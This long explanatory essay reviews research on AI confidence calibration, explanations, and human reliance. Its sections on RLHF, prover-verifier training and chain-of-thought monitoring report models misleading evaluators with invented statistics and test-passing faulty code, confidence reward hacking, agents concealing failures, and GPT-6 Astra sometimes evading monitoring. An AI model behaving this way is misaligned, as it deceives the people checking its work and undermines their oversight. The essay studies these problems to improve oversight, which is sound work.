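Showing readers a model's confidence could help them tell when it is likely to be wrong. This improves their decisions only if the model's internal confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones, the model can express that signal, readers interpret it correctly, and they have a better option than the model's answer when confidence is low.

The models' confidence in this experiment was informative. Their default explanations failed to express it, but wording matched to it did so well enough for readers to adjust their beliefs. However, the readers lacked a better option than the model's answer. When they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.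 Overall, they scored 51 percent with GPT-3.5, which scored 52 percent alone, and 45 percent with PaLM2, which scored 47 percent. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve their answers.

These participants were not experts in the subjects and had only their own knowledge and the model's output to rely on. A doctor who learns that a model has low confidence in its reading of an X-ray can ask a radiologist or order another scan. The same warning could be valuable to her, if current models can give it.

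### Stated confidence in current models

The simplest way to get a warning that an answer may be wrong is to ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study whose analysis was fixed in advance, found that recent models are overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks, where a warning would be most useful, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

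*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Two models scored better than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones.

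A model may have information about the quality of its answer that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced the source of stated confidence by altering activations inside a model. The model forms an estimate while it writes the answer, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it when asked. This estimate contains information about the answer's quality that the token probabilities don't. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence was uninformative even though internal signals were informative, and calls this a "readout failure".

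A model may not learn to express uncertainty unless its training includes examples. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on classical Chinese, without the later training that teaches a model how to respond to people. Its internal signal of uncertainty grew stronger during training but never appeared in its text.

### What "probably" means

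Most replies contain phrases such as "probably" or "I think" rather than percentages. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) found that models attach substantially different probabilities to such phrases than people do. Readers could still learn which probability a model attaches to each phrase if the model were consistent. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models are consistent in this way.

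The researchers gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they generated more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these shares for each phrase a model used, such as "probably". GPT-5's averages predicted its internal confidence with a typical error of 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on a different set. Someone who learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" in one subject could therefore badly misjudge its confidence in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error across subjects was only 0.12, but its phrases differed little in the confidence behind them, and their ranking by confidence changed from task to task.

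Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, can sound more cautious without being less confident. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models before and after training on reasoning examples. Another language model rated the decisiveness of their wording from 0 to 1. After training, a Llama model wrote more hesitations and corrections, and its decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its internal confidence, based on token probabilities, rose slightly from 0.74 to 0.79. The ratings cover the intermediate steps, so they are weaker evidence of how users respond to a final answer.

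Gani and colleagues also found that different measures of internal confidence give different results. Across the seven reasoning and ordinary models they studied, decisive wording correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated sampling. A developer who wants a model's words to match its internal confidence therefore has to choose a measure. Prompts that had made other models' wording more faithful to their internal confidence had almost no effect on reasoning models.

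### Training models to state their confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess costs nothing under this rule, so, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, models have an incentive to guess when they are uncertain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead has the model state its confidence *q* along with its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

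reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

For an answer that has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]

The expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the most reward by stating its true chance of being right. That maximum is *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In experiments, this method substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, even on kinds of questions absent from the training data.

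The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If a developer doubles the penalty, the best expected reward becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, earns zero, so the model would earn more on hard questions by giving such an answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking", shows that it can arise in practice, and sets out conditions that prevent it.

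### How readers use a confidence score

Better statements of a model's confidence help only if people use them well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on uncertain words.

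None of the displays made people more accurate. The group without one was right 65.7 percent of the time, and the others between 61.7 and 64.8 percent, differences that could be due to chance. Shading the uncertain words increased agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent. People who saw scores for each step searched the web on 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent in the group without scores, perhaps because the scores made checking seem unnecessary. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select the scores for quality, and such scores are often too high when the answer is wrong. The experiment therefore tested the kind of signal that users might get today, and a more informative score might work better.

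People can learn to correct a score that is consistently too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly said which colour of dots was most common in a brief animation. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence score could help. After each of 50 judgements, participants learned whether they had been right. With an overconfident AI, they improved from 55 percent correct in the first ten rounds to 87 percent in the last ten, about the same final level as people with a well-calibrated AI. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, participants reached only 69 percent, and 44 percent of them failed to learn the pattern.

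Real users have a harder task than the participants in this experiment. The experiment's scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97 percent correctly, far more than would be possible using the confidence of GPT-3.5 or PaLM2. Participants also got immediate feedback, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may never find out whether its advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received feedback relied less on an unhelpful model, but when they were unsure of their own answer, it still persuaded them 61 percent of the time. In trials without feedback, models changed the minds of unsure participants 89 percent of the time.

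Software can also use a confidence score to decide which cases a person should handle, without showing the score to anyone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this by having people and an AI check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual errors. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the people were right 71.3 percent of the time.

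These people could look things up, unlike the participants who had to answer exam questions from memory, so they had a better option when the AI was unsure. Giving them those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, although Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same data. Showing the AI's verdict and confidence to people checking the uncertain sentences worked less well, and when the verdict was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help.

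## Explanations as a means of checking an answer

A low confidence score indicates that an answer may be wrong but doesn't show where the mistake is. An explanation might reveal a faulty step, which lets the reader judge the answer without relying on the model. Language models often explain their answers without being asked, and developers of simpler systems, such as classifiers that score loan applications, can add software that explains each output. Whether explanations help people catch mistakes depends on the kind of explanation and the task.

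### Faithful, plausible and checkable explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer, plausible if it convinces the reader, and checkable if the reader can use it to find an error. Each property can occur without the other two.

The full list of weights in a large linear model (a formula that multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results) is faithful, but readers won't be convinced by thousands of numbers or be able to find an error from them. HuatuoGPT-Vision's statement that a collapsed lung looks well expanded is only plausible. It reads like a radiologist's report but doesn't show that the model missed the collapse, or why. An explanation can also be checkable without being faithful or plausible. Suppose one program guesses the exit of a maze and another then writes out a route to that exit as 300 moves. The list doesn't reflect how the first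 program made its guess, and it persuades no one at a glance. But anyone can trace the route and see whether it runs through a wall.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for a single decision, an explanation needs to be checkable more than it needs to be faithful. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification is still useful if others can test it. Faithfulness matters more to a developer who wants to know how a model will perform on future cases. For instance, the developer needs to know if a model detects lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, even when the diagnosis is right.

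### The argument that explanations expose mistakes

The case for explanations as a safeguard rests on five premises.

1. When an answer is wrong, its explanation contains a flaw.
2. The reader knows enough to recognise the flaw.
3. Checking the explanation takes less effort than solving the task without it.
4. The reader actually checks it.
5. After finding a flaw, the reader can get a better answer some other way.

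The third premise is the central one, and a little arithmetic shows how much it demands. Let *s* be the effort of solving a task alone, *k* the effort of checking an explanation, and *e* the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. Someone who checks every answer and solves only the tasks where the check fails spends, on average,

*k* + *e* × *s*

Checking saves time on average only if *k* is below (1 − *e*) × *s*. If solving takes 100 seconds and the AI is wrong one time in five, a check has to take less than 80 seconds. A 20-second check brings the average down to 40 seconds.

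But accepting every answer unread takes no time, so checking is worthwhile only if the mistakes would do more harm than the time lost to checking. In this example, a mistake has to be as bad as losing 200 seconds of work. The calculation also assumes that checks and solutions are never wrong, which makes checking look better than it is.

Mazes suit the argument because finding a way through may mean trying dozens of dead ends, while following a drawn path takes moments. Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate in computer science, a piece of evidence that makes a hard problem's solution quick to verify. A valid path confirms that an exit can be reached, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that it can't, since another path to the same exit may exist. A path to one exit also doesn't show that it is the nearest of three.

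Explanations are much less useful for checking a diagnosis. Suppose the emergency doctor's model reports a pneumothorax and marks a faint line near the top of the lung. The mark shows her where to look, but deciding whether the line is the edge of a collapsed lung or a fold of skin takes the same skill as reading the film without help. If the model reports no pneumothorax, there is nothing to mark, and she has to read the whole film herself.

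Explanations in medicine, criminal justice and similar fields usually list the features that influenced the model most. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such lists rarely expose errors. A model can be wrong for a sensible-looking reason, as when it highlights the enthusiastic opening of a film review that ends in disappointment. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a reader who rejects the reason may reject the correct answer too. A reader who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

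### What explanations did in experiments

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in those experiments the AI alone did better than people using it, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. In one test on the nutritional content of food, people alone were right 46 percent of the time, people with an AI that gave explanations 74 percent, and the AI alone 75 percent.

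Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

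On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 percent, and people who also saw highlights supporting that answer scored 88 percent. People and AI together did better than either alone, but the explanations did not measurably add to the improvement. The result was the same on the other two tasks. Poor explanations can't be the whole reason the highlights didn't help, because highlights chosen by a human expert did not clearly help either.

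Two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. For beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so perhaps people knew enough to see that the explanation was bad.

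If the third premise is right, explanations should help when a task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 percent of the time, and half of the 340 participants also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. People who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but there was no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25.

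In further experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer earned more money. This roughly matches the arithmetic above, so overreliance depends at least partly on the effort of checking and the reward for being right, both of which designers can change. But the first premise held in these experiments because Vasconcelos and colleagues built a visible flaw into every wrong explanation, and a language model's wrong explanations may not contain one.

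Results from other studies are consistent with this explanation. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies and judged that explanations allowed verification in five of them, including the mazes and some trivia questions. In all five, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence was enough to produce the improvement. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results had been published.

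Newer evidence still doesn't show that explanations help in general. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, described earlier, found that explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users judged an answer to be accurate because it was fluent or had citations. They also describe experienced programmers who assume that a coding agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save effort, but even together they don't guarantee that the model is right.

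### How training on human approval can make errors harder to see

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the language model to get high predicted ratings. If raters overlook certain errors, a model can earn high ratings by making them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it.

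The study used two small, now outdated models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

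| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error before | Evaluators' overall error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages; ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages; general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs; two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

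The models hardly became more accurate, yet evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. In the first row, evaluators did worse after RLHF than a coin toss would have. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. The evaluators also put in at least as much effort as before, using their full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on the programs.

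RLHF had changed the outputs themselves. Before it, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which showed evaluators that something was wrong. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its programs also became more tangled, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The pre-RLHF version passed 58 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

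Two features of the design limit what the study shows. Evaluators had three minutes to read passages of about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time, so they depended heavily on the model's argument. People with more time might do better. For the programs, Wen and colleagues had no large set of human ratings, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this measure because their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, and it agreed with human judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

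When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems more at fault than reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also tried to detect the errors with a probe on the models' activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code, but theirs did little better than guessing.

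### Training models to write for a weaker checker

Rewarding correctness has its own drawback, because it can make a model's solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

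The team then trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Completeness requires the prover to solve problems correctly and the verifier to accept the solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it. RLHF lacked soundness in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the evaluators accepted too many wrong answers.

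Training alternated between the two models. In each round, a fresh verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then received one of two roles at random, "helpful" (write a correct, convincing solution) or "sneaky" (write an incorrect, convincing one). If *V* is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at that problem, the reward was

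- *V*, if *V* is positive and the solution fits the role;
- −*V*, if *V* is positive and the solution does not fit the role;
- −1, if *V* is zero or negative.

A convincing mistake therefore lowers a helpful prover's reward as much as an equally convincing correct solution raises it. The next verifier was trained on the sneaky solutions and learned to catch them. Over the rounds, the prover generally needed more training to find errors that the verifier missed.

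People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds, although the reward never involved them. By the end, they could judge these solutions as well as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". When they rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier regardless of correctness, they found no significant change in how well people judged its solutions, but that comparison came from a flawed pilot.

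The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers ten times smaller than that range made training unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. A greater limitation is that both models learned from problems with known answers. People most need help checking an answer when nobody knows the correct one, and Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the prover still writes clearly on such problems.

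They suspect that the legibility tax may be avoidable. One model could reason in whatever way gives the best answers, and another could turn the result into a justification that people can check. The justification might not be faithful to the original reasoning, but according to Fok and Weld's argument, it wouldn't need to be.

### Written reasoning as evidence about the model

A reasoning model's written steps, known as its chain of thought, look like an ideal explanation because a reader can check them for errors, as in any worked solution. Developers also use them to look for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. This works only if the steps are faithful, because a supervisor learns little from a flawless argument for an action if the model took the action for a different reason.

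One way to test whether a model's written steps reflect how it reached its answer is to add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the steps mention it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents' written reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, as well as agents' reports that concealed failures. Gani and colleagues found that reasoning models can also sound more hesitant without being less confident.

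This evidence can also be more useful for one model than for the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model's safety card, quoted by Gizmodo, calls the change a "substantial decrease". In tests designed to make Astra evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

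OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. A model can behave better and still be harder to monitor. But when its reasoning reveals less, the claim that it behaves better depends more on other evidence. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

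Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that can run information through the same layers several times before writing the next token, so more of the computation can happen without producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety experts feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

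### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people don't need the model's reasoning if they have a proof, but somebody has to check the proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and noted that, without expert review, it was hard to tell whether they were correct. An expert may need days or weeks to check a long argument and can still miss a gap.

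OpenAI avoided much of this difficulty with another set of results, released in August. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each of the ten results solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Quartz (2026) reports that the results came from Astra before its public release, and that OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript together with proofs in Lean 4. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check whether each step follows. An author can fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", but Quartz found none in these proofs.

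A computer program can check such a proof, so checking requires no mathematical insight. The program would accept the proof even if nobody had read the manuscript, and it would reject a persuasive argument with one invalid step. Like Kirchner's verifier, it is far less capable at mathematics than the model that wrote the proof. Unlike the verifier, it applies fixed rules rather than learning from examples what a correct solution looks like, which makes it much harder to fool.

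People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove, because a small slip in a definition can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. They should also check which axioms the proof assumes, since a proof can contain no "sorry" and still rest on an extra assumption. Both checks usually take much less time than reading the proof. The doctor has no equivalent, because nobody can write "this patient has a collapsed lung" as a formal statement and derive it from an X-ray. A mathematician who wants to use the idea behind one of the proofs on a different problem still has to understand that idea, and knowing that the program accepted the proof doesn't help with that.

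## Teaching people what only the model knows

A chess player can learn from a computer that a move is strong without learning why. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with "move 37", which players still discuss. People had no concept that would have led them to the move. Without such a concept, a player can copy the move but can't use the idea behind it in another game.

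### What the machine has and people lack

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses M for a machine's concepts, knowledge and resulting abilities, and H for those of people. M ∩ H is what both have, H − M is what only people have, and M − H is what only the machine has. Machine-only knowledge is the useful part of M − H.

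They looked for it in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) showed that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the program's activations, even though it had never trained on human games.

Superhuman play doesn't prove that M − H contains anything people could learn, because a program may win by calculating more positions than a person can. Schut and colleagues therefore exclude computing power and look for new knowledge and new ways of using existing knowledge. By this definition, an idea can belong to M − H even if grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) know all its parts, as long as they don't combine them as AlphaZero does.

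### Finding a concept without naming it

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. The search uses these numbers to play out possible continuations, and ends up with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They write it as a vector *v*, a list with one number for each activation in a layer. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a position, they multiply each number in *v* by the matching activation in *z* and add up the results, which gives *v* · *z*. If AlphaZero prefers a line because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along a rejected one. This gives an optimisation problem:

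minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t* up to *T*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Minimising it sets most of them to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is only better than those near it.

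Suppose a layer has three activations. Along the preferred line they are (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and then (0.7, 0.8, 0.1), and along the rejected line they are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and then (0.3, 0.2, 0.4). Only the second activation is higher on the preferred line at both steps, so *v* = (0, 1, 0) meets both constraints. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations. A vector of zeros would also meet every constraint as written, so a working program has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a minimum difference between the two sides.

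Many vectors can fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers add constraints from rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They skip pairs that scored about equally in the search, because AlphaZero may have chosen between those arbitrarily. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers started from positions where two strong versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent of the points in a match. People didn't label the positions, because labels would have limited the search to concepts that already have names, and so to what people and the model both know (M ∩ H).

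### Filters for teachable and new concepts

Most vectors found in this way are useless for teaching, because they represent a familiar idea or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the vector met its constraints. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

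The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any lesson from a stronger player might help. Students learned much more from the prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and extracted the main patterns in the activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* patterns at a time:

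novelty = error using *k* patterns from human games − error using *k* patterns from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed a further 27.1 percent. Together, the two filters left about 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

Filtering by novelty score makes it more likely that a concept belongs to M − H but doesn't prove it. The score shows only that AlphaZero's games represent the concept better than human games do, and human games may still contain it. Grandmasters may also know an idea but seldom play it because it is risky against a human opponent.

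### The queen move to c1

Each surviving vector is a list of thousands of numbers, which nobody can study directly, so Schut and colleagues turned the vectors into puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a prototype position and AlphaZero's continuation. This resembles ordinary chess teaching, in which students solve several problems on one theme and work out what they have in common.

In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on the right side of the board. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to the first row so it can go to c4 and the other pieces can regroup on the left. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage, because the attack on the right can't break through. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev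 and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the grandmaster who saw this position chose the rook capture and thought it was the only way to equalise.

The researchers describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it. Players already know about regrouping pieces, but they seem to lack a sense of when to abandon an attack that looks promising to do it.

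Another concept involves creating a weakness in the opponent's position long before using it. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5 to provoke Black into attacking it by pushing a pawn to h6, then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the black king. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas White would lose without the pawn on h6.

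### Scores of the four grandmasters

Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. The table gives their scores without names, as Schut and colleagues do.

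| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

Schut and colleagues report a 6-point gain for the fourth player, which would fit 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

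The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but that looks too small. Eight rises, three unchanged scores and two falls that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles can't give a standard error much below 0.3 by the usual formula. At 0.3, the average gain is still nearly three standard errors above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely than the published figure implies.

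It is less clear that the players improved because they had learned the concepts. The researchers trained some of the network students on random positions as a control, but they had no comparable group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play on unrelated puzzles before the final test. Such a group could have shown whether the players had simply learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. They assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept, one or two easy ones could account for an improvement.

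The study measured learning by whether players chose AlphaZero's move, which can understate or overstate what they learned. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, but the grandmaster preferred other moves that were just as viable. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. A player can also find the right move without understanding the idea behind it. One grandmaster chose the same pawn advance as AlphaZero before any teaching, but missed the queen move that made the plan work. The same player later failed a puzzle on that concept by rejecting a pawn advance that gained space but gave up material.

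The players' comments are some evidence that they learned more than a set of moves. After seeing the solutions, they could explain why several of the plans worked, and they called some of them new or "not natural". But the study tested only four people, straight after the lesson, so it shows only that such teaching may be possible. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. A stronger test would measure whether players use the ideas in their own games months later and win more often.

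### Tutors that model the learner

The grandmasters saw the same kind of material regardless of what they had misunderstood, and they couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their move. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should teach through conversation instead. Their approach, agentic interpretability, has three parts: the model offers help without waiting for the right question, the conversation runs over many turns, and the model estimates what the person knows and has misunderstood while the person learns how the model works.

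Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers open up a model and study its parts, as Schut and colleagues did to find their vectors. The two approaches can work together. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then choose puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone. They take the idea of setting puzzles at that level from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best on tasks they can manage only with guidance.

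The proposal's examples are hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues explain why the proposal would be hard to test. The learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one, and a researcher can't easily repeat a session or change one feature at a time. If the knowledge is superhuman, people may also be unable to judge whether the model taught it correctly.

Kim and colleagues concede that their method of learning from a model through conversation may work poorly with models that might be deceptive. A conversation can miss important behaviour because it covers only what the model brings up or the person thinks to ask. For high-stakes uses, they recommend inspective methods. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, because a deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes that the researchers can see. In 2025,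 they thought that most advanced models were still cooperative enough to learn from. That assumption has become harder to check, since OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than its predecessor.

Language models can already help with a related problem, in which people know something but can't put it into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o examples of how expert maths tutors had responded to pupils' mistakes, and had it write down the steps behind those responses. They then asked 456 people with no maths tutoring experience to respond to pupils' mistakes. Some had GPT-4o's steps, some had steps that experts had described in interviews, and some had no guidance. GPT-4o's steps narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the steps from the interviews did.

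This knowledge is in H, since the tutors were already using it. Raters could also recognise a good response to a child who thinks that 6 times 9 plus 2 is 99. But no expert can confirm a lesson on an idea from M − H, and there may be no words for the idea.

### Judging what people will find hard

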